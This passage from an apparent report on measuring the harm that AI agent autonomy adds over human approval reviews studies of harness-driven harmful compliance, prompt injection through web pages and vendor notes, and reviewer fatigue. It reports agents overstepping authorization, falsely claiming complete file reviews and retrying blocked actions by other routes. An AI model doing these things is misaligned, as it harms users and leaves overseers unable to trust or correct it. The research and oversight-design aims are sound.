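An assessor can also hold autonomy at the same level for every task. The upgrade then adds 10 events if a person supervises everything and 80 if nobody supervises anything. Each of these figures is useful for a different practical question.

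| Question about the upgrade | Rate before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if the company upgrades and then relaxes supervision? | 16 → 80 | +64 |
| What if it upgrades but keeps its present mix of supervision? | 16 → 40 | +24 |
| What if a person supervises every task before and after? | 10 → 20 | +10 |
| What if the agent works alone on every task before and after? | 40 → 120 | +80 |

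A developer that tests its new model only under supervision could accurately report that the model adds 10 events per 10,000 tasks. That figure would be a poor forecast if customers want the new model so that they can stop supervising it. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs an estimate of the total effect, which requires a guess about how customers will respond. Someone writing an approval policy for a model that is already in use should hold the model fixed and compare levels of autonomy.

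Because capability affects autonomy, the company's gain from reversing the upgrade also depends on whether autonomy falls with it. If the company went back to the weaker model and restored the old approval rules, the rate would fall from 80 to 16. If it changed the model but left 60% of tasks autonomous, the rate would fall only to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28. Ferguson and colleagues raise the same issue about stroke, because exercise can also lower blood pressure. The average share of strokes attributable to physical inactivity was 19.5% when they included such indirect effects and 16.5% when they left them out. They caution that these estimates depend on the accuracy of the assumed causal links. The company's estimate likewise depends on whether its operators would start checking the agent's work again.

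## Experiments that change autonomy and keep the model the same

The invented company chose at random which tasks needed approval, so the difference in harm between its supervised and autonomous tasks could be attributed to autonomy. Most published experiments change the agent's tools, instructions or workload along with its autonomy, and those changes can affect harm more than autonomy does.

### The ideal experiment

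In the ideal experiment, every run uses the same model version, harness, tools, credentials, starting data, and limits on time and computing. For each task, the researchers randomly choose whether the software will hold the agent's consequential actions until a person approves them. After each run, they compare the final state of the files or accounts with the starting state and count the damage.

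Building the approval step into both arms helps keep the agent's instructions the same. In the autonomous arm, the software approves every request at once, so the agent sends the same requests and gets the same replies as in the supervised arm. If the instructions differed, the wording might change how the agent behaves.

This design hides from the agent whether a person is checking, which suits a company that only wants to know how much harm its reviewers stop. But an agent might also take more risks when told that nobody is checking, and that added risk-taking is arguably part of the effect of autonomy. Researchers can measure it by randomizing what the agent is told separately from whether a person checks, as in these invented figures.

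| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks | A person approves | Software approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions mention a reviewer | 20 | 90 |
| Instructions say nobody is checking | 26 | 120 |

The full effect of autonomy is 120 − 20 = 100 events. Researchers who removed the reviewer without changing the instructions would find an effect of only 70 events. The other 30 occur because the agent takes more risks under the new instructions. With a reviewer present, the same change in instructions adds only 6 events, since the reviewer stops most of the extra risky actions.

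Limits on steps and time can also skew the results. An agent uses extra steps to find another route after each rejection, so under a fixed limit it may finish fewer tasks and do less damage for that reason alone. Researchers can leave rejected requests out of the step count and stop the clock while the agent waits for a decision.

Several other things tend to change along with autonomy:

| What changes | How it distorts the comparison | How to hold it fixed |
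|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Work independently" may also encourage haste or persistence | Use the same text in both arms |
| Tools and credentials | An unattended agent often gets wider permissions so that it won't get stuck | Give both arms the same permissions |
| Length of the run | A longer run has more chances for mistakes and for corrections | Set the same limits on steps and computing |
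| Choice of tasks | Operators let agents work alone on easy tasks | Assign tasks at random |
| Detection of harm | Reviewers notice damage that nobody would see in an unattended run | Inspect the final state in both arms |

A chatbot and an agent differ in even more ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) lists four differences between a bare model and an agent built on it: inputs, possible outputs, interactions with the environment, and internal processing. For example, a safety questionnaire might describe an ethical dilemma in a paragraph and offer two answers. An agent in the same situation would have to piece the dilemma together from emails, chat messages and files, and could respond with any action its tools allow.

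### Comparing a model with the agents built on it

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured how much a harness can change a model's behavior. They tested the same OpenAI models without a harness and in each of five harnesses built for scientific work, using 50 requests for harmful chemistry. In the simplest condition, they submitted each request three times without disguising it. A request counted as successful if AI judges found at least one of the three answers harmful.

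The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 and four of the harnesses, along with accuracy on 50 difficult science questions.

| | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare GPT-5.2 | 2% | 62% |
| With STELLA | 2% | 76% |
| With ChemToolAgent | 20% | 68% |
| With Biomni | 24% | 70% |
| With DrugAgent | 72% | 28% |

DrugAgent raised harmful compliance by 70 percentage points, and STELLA did not raise it. The size of DrugAgent's increase depends on the counting rule. If every answer counts separately, the increase is 48.7 points, from 1.3% to 50.0%. The STELLA result is also imprecise, because a test with 50 requests could have missed a real difference of about five points. But no reasonable counting rule would make the two systems' results similar.

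The effect also depends on the model. With the newer GPT-6-Luna, DrugAgent did not increase harmful compliance with direct requests. The 70-point effect therefore applies to one pairing of model and harness, and a developer couldn't use it to predict how DrugAgent would affect a future model.

These are effects of the whole harness, which changes the model's instructions, context and tools as well as its autonomy. Keeping the model the same also didn't hold capability constant, since accuracy on the science questions rose 14 points with STELLA and fell 34 with DrugAgent.

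Lee and colleagues say they don't know which components are responsible. In an exploratory test of GPT-5.5 with adversarial prompts, the success rate was 2% for the bare model and 54% with STELLA. It was 52% with STELLA's external tools disabled and 56% with its memory disabled. Neither component seems to explain much of the increase, but the parts of a harness depend on one another, so removing one can disrupt the rest.

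A more basic reason not to read the 70 points as an effect of autonomy is that the user in this test is the person who wants the harmful chemistry. If the system needed the user's approval to act, the user would give it, so the test leaves out the cases where autonomy matters most, in which the user would have objected.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. This preregistered study collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Two of the three harnesses, including one with several agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That was within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating a harness as equivalent to the bare model.

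The third harness lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces, so most copies were answering open-ended questions. Even without a harness, a question's format can change the score by 5 to 20 points. Part of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from a change in the test, not from how independently the model acted.

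Gringras points out that each harness contains its own internal prompts, so the measured effect is that of the whole harness, prompts included. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Comparing agent harnesses with each other avoids the jump from chatbot to agent, but it doesn't isolate autonomy either. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three personal-assistant harnesses. Hostile content in the agent's working environment led it to complete a harmful action 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw that runs in a sandbox with restrictions on files and network connections, so the main planned difference between those two was what the agent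 could access.

The ranking is uncertain. The benchmark has 120 cases, and 40.0% is 48 of them, but the detailed results for the other two harnesses are consistent with 72 cases each, so those harnesses may have been tested on a different set of tasks. Even if the tasks were comparable, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot would run from about −6 to 23 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the model and harness together. Their comparison doesn't show which harness is safest or estimate the effect of autonomy.

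### When the more independent agent looks safer

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a hidden difference between agents. It tested agents that search the web to answer ordinary questions, adding one unreliable page to the results of the first search. It then checked whether the agent's answer repeated misinformation, promoted a product or went wrong in some other way the page was designed to cause. The main test used 300 questions.

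One experiment compared three set-ups that all used GPT-4.1-mini. In the least independent, the software searched for the user's exact words and gave the results to the model. In the second, the model decided what to search for, up to three times. The most independent was a "deep research" agent, which broke the question into parts, searched, looked for gaps and searched again. An unreliable page misled the three set-ups in 91%, 78% and 57% of runs respectively, so more independence appeared to make the agent safer.

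But the deep-research agent also searched more. The unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so each later search added genuine pages that could contradict it. The model that chose its own searches often stopped too early, and allowing it up to nine searches barely helped because it didn't use them. Dong and colleagues then made both agents run the same number of searches.

| Searches | Model chooses its searches | Deep research |
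|---|---|---|
| Left to the agent, main test | 78% misled | 57% misled |
| 3 required | 50% | 59% |
| 6 required | 44% | 56% |
| 9 required | 37% | 46% |

When the agents ran the same number of searches, the result reversed, and the simpler agent was safer by 9 to 13 points. The more independent agent had appeared safer largely because it searched more.

As with the invented company's upgrade, researchers should match the number of searches if they want the direct effect of independence, but not if they want its total effect, which includes the extra searching. Someone choosing between the two agents as sold should look at the unmatched figures, while a developer who can change the settings should look at the matched ones, because requiring more searches of the simpler agent gives better results than switching to deep research.

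Neither comparison tests autonomy as defined here. In all three set-ups, the user asks a question and waits for the answer. The set-ups differ in how much the model decides and how much fixed software decides for it.

### Changing a single instruction

A cleaner contrast comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a study of whether agents report their work honestly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. They counted a report as misleading if the agent had skipped files and either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

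One experiment tested the effect of delegating work to subagents, which are additional copies of an agent that each do part of a job. The prompt either required the agent to use subagents or forbade it, and the files and the rest of the prompt were identical. Six models each did five review tasks 20 times under each instruction, for 1,200 runs in all. All 1,200 agents followed their instruction, so the difference between the two groups measures the effect of delegation itself, with no need to adjust for noncompliance.

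Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The agents opened 97% of files on average, up from 87%, and reported 70% of the planted defects, up from 50%. Honesty appears to improve or worsen depending on the denominator used to measure it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |
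| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

A user who required delegation would receive fewer misleading reports, even though the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose. Random assignment made the two groups of 600 comparable, but not the 342 and 195 incomplete reviews within them, because delegation affected which reviews were incomplete. The 195 may have come from models or tasks that were already more prone to misleading reports.

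An approval trial can go wrong in the same way. If reviewers mostly catch minor mistakes, the remaining harmful events will be more serious on average, and comparing only harmful events would make approval look harmful. Researchers should therefore count harm across every task they assigned.

The same paper also shows why it matters that the experiment assigned delegation. In a separate set of runs, the agents chose whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, the two models in the experiment that sometimes did, falsely claimed a complete review in 23% of the runs where they delegated and 66% of the runs where they didn't, a gap of 43 points. When delegation was assigned, the gap for the same two models was 15 points (26% with delegation and 41% without). The agents' choices varied with the task, and an analyst who had only the runs where they chose would have overestimated the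 benefit of delegation almost threefold.

The experiment needs three changes to serve as a template for testing autonomy. Delegation doesn't alter the user's involvement, so researchers would replace the delegation instruction with an approval step that the software enforces. They would also need to match the budget across conditions, because agents with subagents read far more of the material and each run continued until the agent finished. Finally, they would need more than five tasks, because twenty runs of each measure the effect precisely on those five but provide little evidence of how much it varies across other work.

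### Experiments on approval itself

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the ideal contrast. A coding agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks when every command ran and in 6.7% when a second AI model had to approve each command. No person took part in either arm, so the result measures the effect of automated checking rather than autonomy.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, did vary the involvement of people. They randomly assigned 450 participants to agents that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had supplied real personal information and marked what they didn't want the others to know. There were three levels of autonomy:

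- The participant approved or edited every message.
- The agent sent messages by itself, but asked for approval when a detector flagged sensitive information.
- The agent sent everything by itself, and the participant could only watch.

The researchers also varied how much personal information the agent could use, giving nine groups of 50 participants. The model, chat and sensitivity detector were the same at every level of autonomy, which makes this one of the better-controlled experiments on the subject. Having participants approve only flagged messages led to less concern about privacy and more trust than having them approve every message. Full autonomy didn't differ significantly from approval of every message on either measure.

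Those outcomes are attitudes, which can differ from the harm. An agent could leak a great deal without worrying a participant who didn't notice. The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had disclosed sensitive information. The share who judged correctly was 68% among those who approved only flagged messages, 62% among those who approved every message, and 58% among those who could only watch. With about 150 people at each level of autonomy, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. To estimate the harm due to autonomy, the experiment would have to count the sensitive details that reached the other people in the chat at each level.

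When a real model wrote the messages, participants encountered different numbers of leaks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoided this by scripting the agent. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some set rules in advance. Because the agent proposed the same actions to everyone, the comparison doesn't depend on whether it overstepped more often in one group than in another.

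A scripted agent can't respond to supervision by proposing something safer after a rejection or becoming bolder after a string of approvals. In Yan's design, recruitment for one of the groups also continued after the others, which weakens the randomization. The design lacks an arm without review, which would take almost no work to add because all seven excessive actions would go through.

### Why a rate of overstepping is not an autonomy effect

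Some of the most quotable figures about autonomous agents come from tests with no comparison. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 286 tasks in which an agent can do more than the user authorized. In one task, the user asks for help with a code error and allows the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts the code there from the user's account. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models and three harnesses.

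Agents overstepped 19.2% of the time in one arm. The effect of autonomy is the difference between that rate and the rate at which unauthorized actions would take effect if a person had to approve every action. We don't have the second rate. If reviewers skimmed and approval cut the rate only to 15%, autonomy would add about 4 points. If approval cut it to 2%, autonomy would add about 17.

The benchmark has a simulated user whom the agent can contact and who refuses any unauthorized action the agent proposes. Requiring this user to approve every action would bring the rate to roughly zero, making the effect of autonomy roughly 19 points. But that figure would hold only for a perfect reviewer, which no company has.

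A risk assessor who wants to measure the harm due to autonomy can't use the total overstepping as a rate of harm, because 36.6% of it was in tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Zhang and colleagues deliberately count these cases because, in their view, exceeding one's authority damages trust whatever the result. That is sensible for their purpose.

The runs in which agents asked the user a question before finishing, 31.8% of the total, resemble a supervised arm. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and 21.6% of the rest, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked more often where the limits of their authority were obvious, or the same caution may have led them both to ask and to stay within those limits. Randomly requiring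 a consultation in half of the runs would test whether consultation itself reduces overstepping.

### How many tasks a rare harm requires

Agents overstep often enough to study with a few hundred tasks. Serious harm is much rarer, and the size of the trial becomes the main obstacle. The formula behind the earlier mailbox calculation gives the number of tasks needed in each arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

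Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates of harm with and without autonomy, z₁ depends on the threshold for statistical significance, and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting the effect. For a threshold of 0.005 and an 80% chance of detection, (z₁ + z₂)² is (2.81 + 0.84)², or about 13.3. At the more usual threshold of 0.05 it is about 7.8, which reduces every figure below by about 40%.

For the invented company's stronger model, p₁ is 0.012 and p₀ is 0.002. The sum in square brackets is 0.01385 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is 13.3 × 138.5, or about 1,840 tasks per arm. The table shows how n changes if the harm is a hundred times rarer, or if autonomy only doubles it.

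| Harmful events per 10,000 tasks, supervised → autonomous | Risk ratio | Tasks per arm | Expected events in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 120 | 6 | 1,840 | 26 |
| 0.2 → 1.2 | 6 | 186,000 | 26 |
| 20 → 40 | 2 | 19,900 | 119 |
| 0.2 → 0.4 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 120 |

The last column explains the pattern. When harm is rare, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀ are both close to 1, so the trial needs about 13.3 × (RR + 1)² ÷ (RR − 1)² harmful events in total, where RR is the risk ratio. That is about 26 events if autonomy multiplies the risk by six, or about 120 if it doubles the risk. This number doesn't depend on how rare the harm is, but rarer harms take more tasks to produce that many events.

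A small trial in which no harm occurs is weak evidence of safety. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote ordinary tasks to see whether an agent would cause harm. To check that the rewriting was responsible, they ran each original task five times and treated its baseline rate of harm as 0% if all five runs were safe. This check removes tasks that nearly always lead to harm, but a task that leads to harm one time in five would still pass about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33.

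After n independent runs without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This limit is 45% for five runs and close to 3 ÷ n for large n, so a company needs about 3,000 harmless runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Repeating tasks is easier than writing new ones, but runs of the same task aren't independent. If a company runs 100 tasks 20 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction divides the 2,000 runs by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The runs are then about as informative as 300 independent tasks for estimating the rate of harm in that arm. Using the same tasks in both arms recovers some of the lost precision, because an unusually dangerous task raises the rate in both.

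A company can also choose tasks on which harm is more likely, such as clearing the largest mailboxes. If harm were ten times as common in both arms, the trial would need about a tenth as many tasks. But the result might not hold for small mailboxes, where autonomy might multiply the risk by a different amount. Counting attempted deletions would also give more events, but reviewers step in only after the agent attempts a deletion, so a trial that counted only attempts could miss the harm that reviewers prevent.

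## How much harm human approval prevents

An approval step prevents harm only when the reviewer refuses a harmful request. In recent experiments, people refused between 14% and 76% of unsafe requests. The same agent's autonomy can therefore appear to cause little of the harm or most of it, depending on who reviewed its requests.

### Reviewer error and the attributable fraction

Suppose an agent attempts U unsafe actions, all equally harmful, and carries out all of them when working alone. Under supervision, reviewers approve a share q of these actions, so the agent carries out qU. The attributable fraction for autonomy is (U − qU) ÷ U = 1 − q. The invented company's stronger model caused 120 harmful events alone and 20 under supervision, so q is one in six and 1 − q is the same 83% as before. This fraction doesn't depend on U, so an assessor describing the agent also has to report how many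 unsafe actions it attempts.

The formula assumes that a refusal is final. But an agent may try another route to the same result, and the reviewer may approve the second request. If each request has a 24% chance of approval and the agent tries three times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. The attributable fraction then drops from 76% to 44%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a limit on such retries. In auto mode, an AI classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

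### What the reviewer can see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how q changes with the information on the screen. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, were each asked to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe.

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the user's rule.

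Each group of 20 volunteers used a different display. The experiment had no autonomous arm, so the third column applies the formula above.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Autonomy's share of the harm | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 | 45% | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 57% | 108 of 120 | 23 seconds |
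| Adds the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 of 120 | 68% | 105 of 120 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 76% | 103 of 120 | 33 seconds |

Autonomy accounts for 45% of the harm in the first row and 76% in the last, although the agent makes the same requests in both.

The last two displays contain the same facts. Reviewers using the log have to connect the earlier steps themselves. The final display has a statement above the buttons that connects them, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the final display cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers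 approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

The 31-point gap between the first and last rows is better supported. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 19 to 43 points if every decision were independent. But each volunteer judged six unsafe requests, and a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's decisions would widen the interval to about 12 to 49 points.

A reviewer who refused everything would have a q of zero, and autonomy would account for all of the harm, so the fall in legitimate approvals from 110 to 103 matters too. The fall looks small only because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people reviewed them in the same way, switching from the conventional prompt to the best display would stop about 3 more unsafe actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile for bank transfers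 but not for calendar entries. People would probably review the requests differently, though. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare.

### A day with seven overreaching actions

Yan's scripted day, from August 2026, tested milder misbehavior. The agent overreached seven times, including by buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

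| How participants gave permission | Overreaching actions that took effect | Autonomy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Approved what an AI reviewer passed to them | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 148 of 245 (60%) | 40% |

Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. The right value of q is 60%, not 67%, because q also includes the actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically.

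After adjustment, the participants who set rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The later recruitment for the rules group probably doesn't explain the gap, which was 25.0 points among people who joined earlier. But the experiment can't show which feature of the rules was responsible, because the groups differed in both when and how they made decisions, and a "never" rule removed some requests before anyone saw them.

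The averages also combine actions with very different results. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Autonomy would account for 12% of the unrequested calls and 79% of the unrequested posts. Leaving out the call, which does little harm, raises the overall share attributed to autonomy in this group from 60% to 68%.

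Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person whose agent offers to add travel insurance may decide she wants it. Such changes of mind can't explain all the approvals, because participants with rules approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. None of the participants had real money or data at stake, and Yan excluded people who worked in software, so the rates may not apply to professional reviewers.

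### Approval in the middle of other work

Participants in both experiments knew their job was to judge an agent's requests, but developers usually approve requests while trying to finish something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to that situation. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times, so q was 86.4% and autonomy would account for only 13.6% of the harm.

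Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. We can use these figures to calculate how many commands would have run under four arrangements.

| Dangerous commands that would run, out of 1,053 | Agent works alone | A person approves | Autonomy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the classifier | 1,053 | 910 | 14% |
| With the classifier | 116 | 110 | 5% |

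The figure of 110 assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew that a classifier was also checking.

A company that replaced human approval with the classifier would reduce the number of dangerous commands from 910 to 116. This drop wouldn't show that autonomy made the agent safer, because the company would have removed the person and added the classifier at the same time. If the classifier is in place both before and after, removing the person adds 6 dangerous commands. The classifier is part of the deployment context, so it has to be the same in both arms of the comparison.

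Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Developers might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own code, or less careful, since the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An assessor who measured only the first few minutes would estimate autonomy's share of the harm at more than three times its later level.

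Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure can't be used as the value of q, because most prompts are probably safe. If 3% of prompts were dangerous, users could approve 97% of all prompts and still refuse every dangerous one.

### Why reviewers miss unsafe actions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make effective oversight harder. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can read them. The user also has her own work to do, and she must check that the agent's actions are safe while relying on it for help. After enough approval requests, she stops reading them closely.

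Some users give up on approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user would have to read the script to know what she was approving.

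Requiring people to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When that limit was 25, sending all 125 test actions for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 actions let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. By the formula, autonomy's share of the harm would be 43% if the reviewer saw every action and 58% if the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64.

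Turan acknowledges that the simulation assumes the fatigue that produces this result, so the exact percentages mean little. But Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on, which is some reason to take the pattern seriously.

Reviewers also need to understand the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

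Seeing the agent fail briefly helped participants catch silent defects. They caught the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The comparison rests on very few people, but it suggests that a company's reviewers may look better than they usually are just after an incident.

Researchers studied this problem in aircraft and factories long before language models. Mitchell and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less its operators practice, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Later researchers ranked systems by their "degree of automation", which rises as a machine goes from gathering information to recommending decisions and carrying them out. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out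 of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that people who monitor such systems become complacent and less vigilant.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation reduced people's workload and improved routine performance, but made them worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft that might collide, and for the other half it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and students with the less automated version resolved those conflicts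 faster.

These findings mean q can depend on how autonomous the agent has been. Someone who spends a year approving an agent's database commands may lose the skill to recognize a bad one. A trial with newly trained reviewers would then overstate how much harm approval prevents a year later. Mitchell and colleagues claim that this loss of skill is already happening with AI agents, but they rely partly on self-reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

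### Harm from waiting for approval

Approval can also cause harm by making a system wait. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some taxis added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

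According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". San Francisco cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

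To include harm that supervision causes, let D be the number of such events. The supervised arm then has qU + D events, and the fraction attributable to autonomy becomes 1 − q − D/U. Suppose an agent attempts 120 unsafe actions, reviewers approve 29, and delays cause 10 harmful events of similar severity. The attributable fraction falls from 76% to 68%. If delays caused more than 91 such events, supervision would do more harm than it prevented.

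The published facts are not enough to apply this formula to the San Francisco case. The waiting cars contributed to D, but U depends on how many cars would have entered a junction unsafely without confirmation. Waymo also says that the outage was the main cause of the gridlock. The case still shows that D can rise sharply in an emergency, when requests arrive together and delays do the most harm. A trial run only on ordinary days would not measure that increase.

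### Actual and best feasible supervision

An assessor can compare an autonomous agent with one under the supervision people actually give, or with one under the best feasible supervision. Suppose a company's agent attempts 120 unsafe actions. The company uses the conventional prompt from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues but could adopt the best display.

| What happens to the 120 unsafe actions | Number |
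|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse them with the present prompt | 54 |
| Reviewers would refuse them only with the better display | 37 |
| Reviewers would approve them with either | 29 |

The table assumes that anyone who refuses a request with the present prompt would also refuse it with the better display. Removing approval would add 54 harmful actions, so when the company decides whether to turn off its present approval step, it should compare having no approval with actual supervision, using the 45% figure. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it asked whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

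The 76% figure includes the 37 actions that the company could prevent by improving its approval step. This makes it more useful than the 45% figure for deciding whether to pay for better review, or whether an agent should work alone on something as important as a production database. The company should publish both figures, because readers who saw only the 45% might think that human approval could never achieve much, while readers who saw only the 76% might think that the present prompt already stopped 91 of the 120 actions. Neither figure shows whether autonomy caused the harm from the 29 actions that a reviewer would have approved anyway.

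Whether a safeguard is an improvement can depend on what it replaces. In an earlier test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action themselves.

"Best feasible" supervision has to be supervision that real people could keep up. With a perfect reviewer, q would be zero and autonomy's share would be 100% for every agent, so the result would be no use to the company. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, such as enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and letting them review related actions together. A trial of feasible supervision should include whichever of these the company would pay for and run long enough for the reviewers to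 get tired.

They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, which would let a company measure q directly. If its reviewers approved 60 of 200 planted requests, q would be 30% and autonomy's share 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones and rare enough not to put reviewers on alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

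As agents take on longer jobs, people can't approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. The data should include the requests that reviewers refused. An agent that attempted 120 unsafe actions under the best display would have only 29 harmful actions on its record. If the company relaxed approval because 29 seemed acceptable, it should expect about four times as many harmful actions.

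## Estimating the effect of autonomy from deployment records

A company that already uses agents has records of far more tasks than it could put through a trial. But people chose which tasks to supervise, so a raw comparison of autonomous and supervised work can make autonomy look more dangerous or much safer than it is.

### How people choose what to delegate

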